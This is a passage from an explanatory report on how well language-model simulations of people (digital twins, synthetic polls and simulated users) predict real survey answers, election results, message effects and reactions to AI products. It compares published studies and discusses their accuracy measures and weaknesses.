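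The twins showed no improvement in the economic games. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the demographic personas missed people's choices by 0.27 on average, and the twins with both kinds of information missed by 0.29. Assuming that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. On average, the simulated players stayed too close to the choice that would earn them the most money. Because the people, the interviews and the model were the same as for the survey questions, the failure must have something to do with the kind of behaviour the twins had to predict.

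Three of the study's authors founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Nineteen new studies

The first test of the Twin-2K-500 twins also looked encouraging, but its accuracy measure gives fairly high scores even to random answers. On 88 held-back questions, the twins were 71.7% accurate and people who were retested were 81.7% accurate, so the twins' relative accuracy was about 88%. Random answers scored 59.2%, for a relative accuracy of 72%. The measure gives credit for near misses, so answering 6 instead of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 loses only a sixth of the marks.

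Some individual results were much worse than the average suggests. About 45% of the people supported more deportations of illegal immigrants, compared with 26% of their twins. Another question offered a vaccine that would kill 5% of those who took it but prevent a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, compared with only 4% of the twins. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins correctly answered 54, compared with only about a tenth of the people.

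Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then gave the same twins a much harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which *Science Advances* published in 2026. The team included several of the researchers who had built the dataset, so they had little reason to want the twins to fail. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods, and 1,784 people took part. The researchers registered their 164 outcomes in advance and compared each person's answers with those of their own twin, played by GPT-4.1.

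| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a scale from 1 to 7, the twins missed by about 1.5 points on average, compared with about 1.6 for a model that knew nothing about the person. The difference in accuracy between the twins and the demographic personas was not statistically significant. The twins improved the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still low and roughly as strong as the link between height and intelligence. The average answers were off by 0.35 standard deviations, enough to turn an even split into 64% against 36%.

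Peng and colleagues identify five distortions, the first two of which concern how little the twins differ from simpler simulations. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to the real person's. They were even closer to the demographic personas' answers, which Peng and colleagues take as evidence of stereotyping. This comparison is somewhat biased against the twins, because human answers contain much more noise than simulated ones. Even a very good prediction might be closer to another prediction than to the answer the person happened to give that day. The lack of variety in the twins' answers is more convincing evidence.

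The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

A fourth distortion is ideological. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people than their human counterparts' answers did, and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more favorable to technology, rating algorithmic hiring as more acceptable and targeted online advertising as less intrusive. This is the opposite of the error D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found in Europe, though the questions and countries differ.

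The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins tended to answer factual questions correctly and choose the sensible option. People often keep whatever option a form has preselected, which psychologists call a default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but none in a new one, probably because they had learned the classic result from their training text. Predicting how many customers will leave an AI company's new data-sharing setting switched on is more like the new experiment.

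### How a high hit rate and a low correlation can both be true

Accuracy measures how far each prediction is from the person's answer, while correlation measures whether the people with higher predicted answers really gave higher answers. An invented example with five customers who rate an AI assistant from 1 to 5 shows how the two come apart:

| | Ana | Ben | Carl | Dina | Eve | Accuracy | Correlation |
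|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Everyone gets the typical rating | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 90% | None |
| Every rating is one point too low | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 75% | 1.0 |

The predictions in the middle row are close to everybody's answer but don't show who likes the assistant most. Those in the bottom row put the customers in the right order but would lead the company to think its product was worse than it is. The twins in the 19 studies were more like the middle row. Most of their accuracy came from what people generally say, and only a little came from information about the individual.

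The size of the correlation also depends on how researchers calculate it. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran six newer or different models on the Twin-2K-500 data and got accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%, about the same as before. Most correlations across people on a single question were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across several questions for the same person were medium to large. These are much easier to achieve, because a model can predict the pattern of a person's answers fairly well without knowing anything about the person.

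### When a person's earlier answers help

The 19 studies used an older model than the Stanford rerun, but that is probably not the main reason their results were weaker. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none of their set-ups reached a correlation above 0.232.

The researchers also trained a standard statistical model on other participants' answers to each new question. Even with data from 650 people, including all 500 earlier answers from each, the correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers stayed below 0.29. So the 500 answers, most of them about personality, reasoning and money, contained little that could predict whether someone would share a news article or object to a hiring algorithm. The Stanford twins did best when they used survey answers and interviews about people's lives and opinions to predict other answers on those subjects.

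Zhang and Ma found direct evidence that the relevance of a person's earlier answers matters more than their quantity. They gave digital twins different selections of those answers and had them fill in a personality questionnaire. A small selection closely related to personality worked almost as well as the full set, and demographics alone did much worse.

In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models five demographic traits and 28 answers from each respondent to a 2024 Taiwanese election study, then asked them to predict that person's answers to 14 other questions in the same survey. When given no examples of other respondents' answers, the best model was right 52.1% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer scored 46.6%, and a random forest trained on about 960 other respondents scored 58.3%.

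The models had considerable help. Each of the 14 questions had at least one related question among the 28, and the prompt also included the percentage of the population that gave each answer. A company asking about an unreleased product would not have those percentages.

Accuracy varied greatly by subject. The three models averaged 67% on which party would best improve welfare and 23% on where the respondent stood between Taiwanese independence and unification with China. The second question has an 11-point scale, which makes an exact match harder, but the random forest still reached 56%. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models hedge on such a sensitive subject. This is doubtful, since two of the three models spread their answers more widely than the real respondents did. The 28 political answers were not enough for the models to place people on the most important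 division in Taiwanese politics.

It is also difficult to predict people's later answers from their earlier ones. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a long-running Dutch panel to predict people's answers in 2023 from those they had given before. A model with no information about the person matched 47.8% of the answers. With 34 background variables, the three models matched between 48.6% and 51.5%. Adding a summary of the person's survey history and the most relevant earlier answers raised this by only about two percentage points, to at most 53.6%.

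The twins were better at estimating how the whole sample would answer. On the Jensen–Shannon scale, where 0 is a perfect match, GPT-5.4's error fell from 0.53 with no personal information to 0.31 with the full history, which is still far from a match. The researchers also sorted the real people and their twins separately into groups with similar answers, and the two sets of groups had almost nothing in common.

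Jia and colleagues also found that the level of agreement among people best predicted whether a twin would answer a question correctly. Twins did well on yes-or-no questions, common answers, and subjects such as family and religion. They did badly on rare answers and subjects that depend on personal experience. Accuracy was fairly even across age groups and between men and women, whereas Smith and colleagues got uneven results with American twins.

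### Asking a standing panel about each release

An AI developer might interview 1,000 customers once, build their twins and then ask the twins about every new model, feature or price. At the Stanford rate of $60 a person, the developer would pay participants $60,000, and each later question would cost very little. This could be good value if the developer kept asking about subjects the interviews covered. Twins built from long interviews about chatbots, privacy and work would probably do better than twins built from personality tests. But a release worth forecasting often does something new, and the earlier answers are least likely to help then.

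The twins would also get out of date. A person interviewed before using an AI agent may feel quite differently after six months with one, but their twin would still be based on the old interview. Telling the twins about recent events may not be enough. Zhang and Ma gave twins different dates and different news about the COVID-19 pandemic, some of it invented, and most models' accuracy hardly changed. DeepSeek V4-Flash stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% throughout. The models usually recognised the dates and events, but this information mostly did not change their answers.

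Hyper-rational twins may be particularly bad at predicting complaints. Real customers skim an announcement, misunderstand a price change or get angry about a feature they have not tried. A twin's response might be much calmer because it reflects an accurate reading of the whole announcement. This is a guess, since none of these studies tested reactions to an actual release, but it fits the twins' near-perfect knowledge and their willingness to take the risky vaccine.

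Digital twins look more promising for comparing two versions of an announcement than for predicting the reaction to one. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the twins exaggerated the effects but ranked them roughly correctly by size, with a correlation of 0.92. Five experiments are very few, though. Simulations based only on a paragraph that people had written about themselves did about as well, so a developer who just wants to choose between drafts may not need two-hour interviews.

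Trends across releases would be harder to trust. If satisfaction among the twins rose from 60% to 70%, the developer could not tell whether customers liked the new version more or whether its description had led the model to give higher ratings. A one-point rise in a twin's score also may not mean the same as a one-point rise in a person's. In Zhang and Ma's personality tests, twins' answers often fell into roughly the same five traits as people's, but for more than half of the questions, the link between question and trait was stronger or weaker than in people.

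A developer with such a panel could simply ask some of its real members. In the 19 studies, a statistical program trained on about 180 people's real answers predicted the other people's answers with the same correlation as the twins, and about 75 people's answers were enough to match the twins' accuracy. Surveying 200 randomly chosen members would also give an estimate of overall support with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

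## Forecasts on new questions and results not yet known

Most tests of silicon samples use surveys that people answered months or years earlier. The published results may be in the language model's training data, so a good match could come from recall instead of prediction. Recall can't help a company that is launching a new product nobody has been polled about yet.

Researchers can fairly easily guard against recall by using results that appeared after the model's training cut-off, the date after which it has seen no data. But a researcher who already has the human answers can still try several prompts and keep the one that works best. In *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models* (Cummins, 2026), defensible choices of model, prompt format and background information moved the correlation between simulated and human data from 0.23 to 0.84. A prospective test removes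 this freedom because the researcher fixes the forecast before the human result exists or before anyone publishes it.

A prospective test still lets the model use what it knows about people, including old polls on similar subjects. That seems fair, since a human forecaster would use them too. But a new question can be about something familiar. A survey might ask for the first time whether people like their local shops, though they have had opinions about those shops for years. Forecasting the reaction to a new AI product is harder because people haven't formed opinions about it yet.

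### An early failure on a new event

In *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023) ran one of the first tests on an event that happened after the model's training data ended. They used a version of ChatGPT with training data up to September 2021 and compared its answers with those from the Cooperative Election Study of autumn 2022. For each simulated person, ChatGPT wrote a short letter to a newspaper about a policy and gave that person's position as a number. The researchers collected 56,000 answers for about $18.

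On most of the seven questions, ChatGPT's average answers were roughly right for each ideological group. Across the five groups, from very liberal to very conservative, its averages correlated with the human averages at 0.98 on banning abortion and 0.97 on approval of the Supreme Court. Putting the five groups in the familiar left–right order is enough to produce a high correlation, so these figures are less impressive than they look. On whether people feel safe around the police, the correlation was 0.93, but the simulated liberals reported feeling much less safe than real ones did.

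The exception was Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The prompt mentioned the invasion but gave no news about it. Real Americans supported US involvement almost regardless of ideology. ChatGPT predicted much less support overall, and opposition among very liberal people. Sanders and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT extended the left's opposition to earlier wars, such as the one in Iraq, to this one, even though Joe Biden and other Democrats wanted to help Ukraine fight.

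All seven sets of human answers came from after the cut-off, so timing alone can't explain the failure. The sides in the abortion debate were already well known in 2021, but the sides over Ukraine had not yet formed. A new AI law could cause the same problem if, say, a Republican president backed strict rules and a model assumed Republicans would oppose them. Still, the failure was on one question put to a model that is now very old.

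### Where a much stronger simulation still fails

Verasight's most careful synthetic poll, from June 2026, started with 1,000 profiles of adult citizens from census data. Statistical models fitted to about 15,000 real interviews then estimated each profile's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news source. GPT-5.4 estimated how likely each simulated person was to give each answer to 16 questions. Verasight calls these simulated people digital twins, but each one combines a real census record with estimated opinions, so the answers can't be checked against a real person's.

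The average error was 6.6 percentage points but varied greatly by question. The questions had different numbers of answer options, so the last column below converts each error into the share of simulated people who would have to change their answer to match the human result.

| Question | Answer options | Average error, in points | Would have to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which party to support for Congress | 3 | 1.8 | 3% |
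| Approval of Donald Trump | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
| Whether military operations in Iran are a good use of taxes | 3 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Easier immigration for skilled workers | 5 | 4.1 | 10% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13% |
| Tax cuts or social spending | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

The first two errors are about as large as the difference a pollster would get by repeating a survey of 1,000 people. The strike in Venezuela happened after GPT-5.4's training, so the model had little basis for estimating how much people had heard about it. But the simulation also did badly on statehood for Washington, which is an old issue, so familiarity with the subject is only part of the explanation.

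Party seems to matter more. According to Verasight, party, ideology and past vote together account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and in which party people support for Congress. A model given these facts about a person needs little else to predict either one. Opinion on AI is harder to forecast this way, because Republicans and Democrats now report similar levels of concern about it. In an earlier Verasight test on 52 questions about health, education, technology and other subjects, the average error was 14.5 points. That test used GPT-5.2 and a simpler method, so the two averages are only loosely comparable.

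As with other silicon samples, adding simulated people hardly helped. Increasing their number from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. The model's knowledge of the subject matters more. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) propose measuring that knowledge by its "equivalent sample size", the number of human observations a statistical program would need to learn from to predict equally well. In tests on data from after the training cut-off, the model's knowledge was equivalent to about 20 to 600 observations, depending on what it was predicting.

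Verasight had more success with step-by-step reasoning about each person, which reduced the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Combining GPT with Claude made almost no difference. Adding current news to the prompts made most answers worse, because the simulated people responded to the news summary as if it were an instruction and their answers became too alike. This could be a serious problem for an AI developer, who has to describe a new product to a model before it can react.

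Another fix worked better on recent events. Verasight asked a model to research each topic and estimate the national result directly, then shifted every simulated person's probabilities so that their average was halfway between the original result and this estimate. However, a model researching a recent event may find real polls about it, and there will be none about a product that nobody has seen.

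The prompt also specified how common "don't know" answers should be, such as 2–5% on presidential approval and 18–35% on obscure policies. This is a sensible way to stop a simulation from giving everyone an opinion, but it relies on the researchers' knowledge of polling. A company would have to guess how many people will have no view of its product. The model's fees also understate the cost of the simulated poll. Verasight estimates that the 15,000 interviews behind it would cost $65,000 to $70,000.

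### The 2026 Senate elections

A forecast of a survey result can usually be checked only against another survey, which has its own errors, whereas an election forecast can be checked against a vote count. *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht's (2026) sceptical blog post about silicon samples, uses this difference to separate forecasting from measurement. Unlike the number of ballots a candidate receives, the share of voters who would choose that candidate today is a fuzzy quantity. Recht sees nothing wrong with using a model to forecast the ballot count without talking to voters. On this view, a silicon sample should be judged by how well it forecasts.

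Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports such a test on 14 competitive races. For each state, Morris, Leff and Enns drew 1,000 personas from a population model calibrated to the 2024 election results and to Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. They asked GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, how each persona was likely to vote. They froze the forecasts five weeks before election day. After the election, they compared the forecasts and the polling averages from the date of the freeze with preliminary returns.

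| | Silicon samples | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error, in points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans, in points | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners predicted, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error across races. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so errors of 3 and 9 points average 6 but have a root mean square error of √((9 + 81) / 2) ≈ 6.7.

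These errors are in the margin between the two parties. If a forecast is 4 points too high for one candidate and 4 too low for the other, the margin is off by 8. An error of 8.3 points in the margin is therefore about 4 points of vote share, which is smaller than most of the errors in Verasight's earlier poll.

The figures also show where the extra error came from, since

(root mean square error)² = (average lean)² + (scatter around the lean)².

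The scatter was about 6.0 points for the silicon samples and 5.1 for the polls. Roughly two thirds of the difference in squared error came from the silicon samples' stronger lean towards Republicans. Calibrating the personas to 2024, when Trump won, may have contributed to that lean if voters had since moved away from the party. But the polls also leaned Republican, so some of the movement probably came late or was missed by both methods.

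In these 14 races, a current model failed to match ordinary polling averages on a task that suits it. Elections have known parties and past results for every state, which a new AI product lacks. The races were all on the same day and the errors were mostly in one direction, so they are closer to one test than to 14. The result doesn't prove that polls will always do better, and a difference of one correctly predicted winner means very little.

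The simulation usually got the direction of differences between groups in the electorate right (its correlation with a large survey of voters was 0.79), but it made the differences too small. It did worst on young people, independents who lean towards neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. These are the voters whose choices party predicts least well. Party may also be a poor predictor of how most of the public reacts when a company announces a new AI assistant.

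### Predicting the effect of a message or policy

Sometimes a forecaster only needs to know whether a change will make a difference. For example, a government might want to know whether explaining a new AI rule would increase support for it. Researchers call the resulting change in support a treatment effect.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues obtained the strongest favourable result in 2024. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants, according to Stanford's *AI Forecasting* page. GPT-4 simulated people's responses with and without each treatment. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

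The second figure matters more because recall is unlikely to explain it. It doesn't show that GPT-4 was better at predicting unseen studies, since those were different experiments and may have been easier. The test also wasn't fully prospective, because the researchers already had the human results when they ran it. It is still much better evidence than a match with a famous poll.

If effects follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.85 means that GPT-4 would identify the larger of two randomly chosen effects about 82% of the time, which would be very useful to someone choosing between messages. But two effects from this archive may come from experiments on completely different subjects, while a developer usually has to choose between drafts of one announcement. Suppose the drafts' effects vary half as much as those in the archive, and the model's errors stay the same size. The correlation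 would then fall to about 0.63, and the model would pick the better of two drafts about 72% of the time.

Megastudies, which compare many treatments in one large experiment, match the developer's problem more closely. Hewitt and colleagues found lower correlations in megastudies, though the model still did about as well as experts. The Silicon Sample Benchmark scores predictions of a megastudy made before its results are revealed, so neither recall nor differences in subject between experiments can inflate the score.

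GPT-4 has also done well within a single complex study. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested its forecasts of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. They correlated at 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts. Forecasts from the older GPT-3.5 correlated at only 0.07, so a better model made a large difference here, unlike in Verasight's polls.

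These correlations can all be high even if every predicted effect is far too large. For example, if three explanations of an AI rule raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points, a model that predicts 5, 10 and 15 has a perfect correlation and ranks them correctly. A government that believed those predictions might launch the rule with the third explanation and expect a comfortable majority, but support would rise by only 3 points. The predictions in Hewitt and colleagues' study were too large on average, as were those of the digital twins built from long interviews.

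Models also make serious errors when the real effect is zero, often predicting a significant effect where human experiments find none. A ranking doesn't reveal this error, because it puts one message first even if all ten are useless. So a model can rank effective messages well and still be poor at predicting whether a message has any effect.

Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, wrote a commentary on the version of Hewitt and colleagues' study that *Nature* published in 2026. He similarly distinguishes predicting which message works better from predicting how large the difference will be. He also notes that combining the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone, which suggests that the two make somewhat different mistakes.

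*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested a related approach, in which models read the registrations and analysis plans of experiments and forecast the results without internet access. The paper concludes that such forecasts can already be useful, including for designing experiments. It covers only outcomes that the researchers could standardise and match closely to the original plans. A company using this approach would also need a clear plan, because the question "how will people react?" does not specify a treatment, a comparison group or an outcome.

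*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared simulations with large international experiments on climate-related messages and other interventions. How closely the simulated answers resembled human data was a poor guide to whether the estimated effects were right. A vendor's silicon sample could therefore closely match last year's survey and still mispredict the effect of a new message.

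### A preregistered test on new survey questions

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (November 2026) reports the most careful prospective test of survey answers. Bafna, MacComas, Bader and Gligorić tested whether a simulation could help choose questions for a survey. They built a digital twin of each of the 1,271 people who had answered the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, giving GPT-4.1 the person's demographics and answers to 258 questions. On 8 July 2026, they registered its predictions for 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey, before 1,161 residents answered them.

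The researchers ranked the questions by their average answer, by how much the answers varied and by the difference between pairs of groups. They compared the model's rankings with the human ones. The last column below gives the correlation between the rankings from two random halves of the human sample, which shows roughly how much of each ranking is noise.

| Questions ranked by | Model and humans | Two halves of the human sample |
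|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variety of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| City residents compared with county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Black residents compared with White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Full-time workers compared with unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Conservatives compared with liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The correlation of 0.71 for average answers is well above the 0.22 and 0.19 achieved with two simple statistical methods based on the 2025 answers. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, so the model might have seen earlier results for those. But without them the correlation rose to 0.80, so recall is unlikely to explain the result. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few questions, and the 95% interval around 0.71 runs from 0.34 to 0.90.

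The model correctly predicted the direction of the difference between city and county residents on 86% of questions, and did equally well on the difference between Black and White residents. It was right on 71% of questions for employment and 52% for ideology, the latter about the same as guessing. The ideology result was low partly because liberals and conservatives in Baltimore hardly differed on these questions, most of which were about topics such as transport, housing and local businesses. Even the two halves of the human sample did not agree well on the ranking.

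The model predicted the size of the differences between groups much less reliably than their direction. When the researchers ranked the questions by size alone, the model did better than chance for city and county residents but not for the other pairs of groups. The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones. In the simulation, 85% of people walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real residents, and 75% wanted to stay in their current home, compared with 30%. The simulated and human distributions differed significantly for 20 of the 22 questions.

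The simulated residents also knew too much. Only 4% said they knew nothing about Homeland, a Baltimore neighbourhood, compared with 56% of real residents. A simulation of the public's reaction to an AI product would probably have the same problem, because a model that has just read the product's description may be poor at simulating someone who has never heard of it.

TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (August 2026) reports that GPT-4 anticipated the overall pattern of about 600 people's answers to a personality questionnaire months before they took it. But personality is one of the most heavily studied subjects in psychology, so the model had plenty of related material to learn from.

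The Baltimore questions were new, but most were about familiar parts of people's lives, and the model already had 258 answers from each person. A company could reasonably hope for similar results when ranking ten possible features of an existing chatbot by their appeal to current customers, but it has less reason to expect them for a kind of product those customers have never used.

### Vendors' accuracy claims

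Companies that sell simulated audiences often advertise smaller errors than independent researchers find. StatSocial, for example, claims an error of 3.3 points, half the average in Verasight's June study. The comparison means little without knowing which questions each company used. The five most accurate of Verasight's 16 questions have an average error of 3.4 points, so the same simulation could look about as good as StatSocial's if Verasight had asked only those five. This is not evidence that StatSocial selected its questions in this way.

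A buyer would also want to know whether the human results were already public, how many answer options each question had, and how many set-ups the vendor tried before reporting one.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has the opposite interest. But its June report includes near-perfect results for the method on two questions, and the wording and error for all 16 are public. Freezing the Senate forecasts in advance also left less room for bias, though Verasight still chose the model and the method. An independent team with a better method might have made more accurate forecasts.

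A buyer can avoid relying on either side by running a small prospective test. The Baltimore researchers ran theirs between finishing the questionnaire and sending it out. An AI developer that already surveys its customers could ask a vendor for predictions at the same point. The test would cost little beyond the simulation, and it would use the developer's own questions and customers.

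## Simulated users and real reactions to AI products

A survey can show whether people expect to like a new AI assistant, but a company also needs to know what they will do once they have it, such as whether they will come back the next day or cancel. A simulation that predicts survey answers may fail to predict behaviour, as digital twins did in economic games. To predict behaviour, developers often use simulated users, which are language models that play customers or chat partners and talk to the product.

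### How a simulated user works

A simulated user needs a persona and a goal. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents (AI systems that can change bookings and orders as well as talk), a language model might play a customer returning an air purifier. Its instructions tell it to reveal details gradually. The agent sees only the customer's messages and the shop's policies and database. The two talk until the customer decides the task is finished, and a program then checks whether the database contains the right changes. The developer can also ask a language model to rate the agent, as a customer would on a feedback form.

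*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) compares this method with two others. A benchmark sends every model the same fixed messages. In an A/B test, a company gives some real users a new version and compares them with users who still have the old one. A simulated user, like a real one, responds to what the product says, so an early mistake can change the rest of the conversation. For example, if a simulated customer patiently rephrases a request where a real one would give up, the rest of the conversation would not have happened with the real customer.

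### Customers who are too easy to serve

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States and 31 language models play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one. A developer who tested with that model would see about two fifths fewer failures than one who tested with people.

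Simulated customers are easier to serve partly because of how they write. A real person returning the air purifier typed only a name and ZIP code when the agent asked for them, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, replied in polite, complete sentences and finished in three.

Three other studies found similar differences. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also used τ-bench, with people from four countries. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations with maths tutors and writing assistants, and *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied open-ended chats. GPT-4o simulated the users in every row below.

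| Users' messages | Real users | Simulated users | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Contain "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Contain a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Average length, to a maths tutor | 15.5 words | 89.5 words | Dou and colleagues |
| Naturalness, from 1 to 10 | 7.28 | 2.27 | Kirk and colleagues |
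| Flattery of the assistant, from 1 to 10 | 1.18 | 3.41 | Kirk and colleagues |

Newer, more capable models than GPT-4o do not reliably simulate customers better. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100 of how closely simulated users match real ones. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, barely more than the much smaller GPT-4o mini at 72.1. Four models trained specifically to imitate people or users scored between 46.9 and 67.2, partly because they struggled to follow the instructions. Training may still be worth pursuing, since *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that its trained simulators' ratings matched real users' ratings more closely than did the ratings of models that had only received instructions.

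Better instructions have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people, but the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The choice of model to simulate users can also change the result. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and got a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customers and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched to a newer simulator between two releases could mistake a higher success rate for an improvement in the product.

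Simulations can also point developers to the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real ones. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the simulated conversations but only 24% of the real ones. Real users caused most of their own failures, for instance by misunderstanding something or doing only part of the task. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would have less reason to design the product to handle such mistakes.

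### Which customers the simulation fits

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. They chose 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. On these tasks, the agent's success rate with simulated customers ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With Americans who spoke Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost exactly the simulated average. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, it succeeded 39.4% of the time.

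The gap was larger among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% versus 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 members. Success rates among young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

The simulation matched real users less closely on individual tasks than on average. On tasks where the agent had failed all five times with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with real American users. Chance explains some of this difference. An agent with a true success rate of 30% will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, so some of the tasks that looked impossible were probably only difficult. But chance can't explain the gap between dialects, because both groups' tasks came from the same set of 18.

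### Why rankings survive better than ratings

Simulated ratings are often too generous. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the real customers' conversations and complete the same feedback form. When asked whether the agent felt human-like (no, partially or yes), GPT-5.1 gave an average answer more than one step higher than the customers' average. It overestimated their willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, but rated task completion slightly lower than they did.

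Simulated users can also be more negative than real ones. In *InterviewPlayground* (2026), a simulation for testing AI interviewers, they reported less comfort and a worse overall experience. Simulated and human results correlated strongly, at 0.74 or more, on the other ten measures, but only at 0.60 and 0.67 on these two, which seem the most relevant to whether people will like a product.

Comparisons between products are more reliable. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants. Without detailed user profiles, the simulated and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 for maths tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding profiles raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $6.50 for a human one.

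This is probably the best evidence in favour of simulated users, but the profiles came from the same conversations that the simulation was meant to reproduce. They included details such as how long each person's messages were and how that person gave feedback. A company has no such conversations for an unreleased product. It could take profiles from users of an older product, which might work well for a new version of a chatbot but less well for a product people would use differently.

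Kirk and colleagues show that simulated users can rank models correctly overall even when most individual predictions are wrong. They asked 530 people from 52 countries to chat with four models without knowing which was which, then rank them. GPT-4o simulated each person using their demographics, values and description of how an AI should behave. The models' overall popularity among the simulated users correlated at 0.98 with their popularity among the real people, and the order was the same. However, a simulated user chose the real person's favourite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even when GPT-4o read the person's real conversations, it chose correctly only 40.1% of the time. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

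Individual errors matter little for a ranking if they favour no particular product, because they average out over hundreds of people. Whether they favour one depends on the study's design. The doubles ranked the first model in the list best 44.9% of the time and the last one only 7.2% of the time. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so this bias cancelled out. If a company had always listed its new model first, the bias would have inflated that model's ranking regardless of its quality.

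Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all simulated users share, and these can change the order of closely rated models. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it reversed the order of the top two models, which people had rated only about 1.5 points apart out of 100. *EIBench* (2026) tested how well models help people manage their emotions, and found that two simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other but at 0.82 and 0.70 with the human ranking. The two models that people ranked highest were in the middle of both simulated rankings. A company could reasonably use simulated users to discard the worst of ten candidates, but it would need real users to choose between the best two or three.

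There is less evidence from live products. In *AgentA/B* (2025), simulated shoppers used Amazon's website with either a full or a shortened panel of search filters, and the difference between the two versions went in the same direction as in a large test with real shoppers. This is encouraging, but a random guess would have a 50% chance of getting the direction of a single comparison right.

### Customers who lose interest

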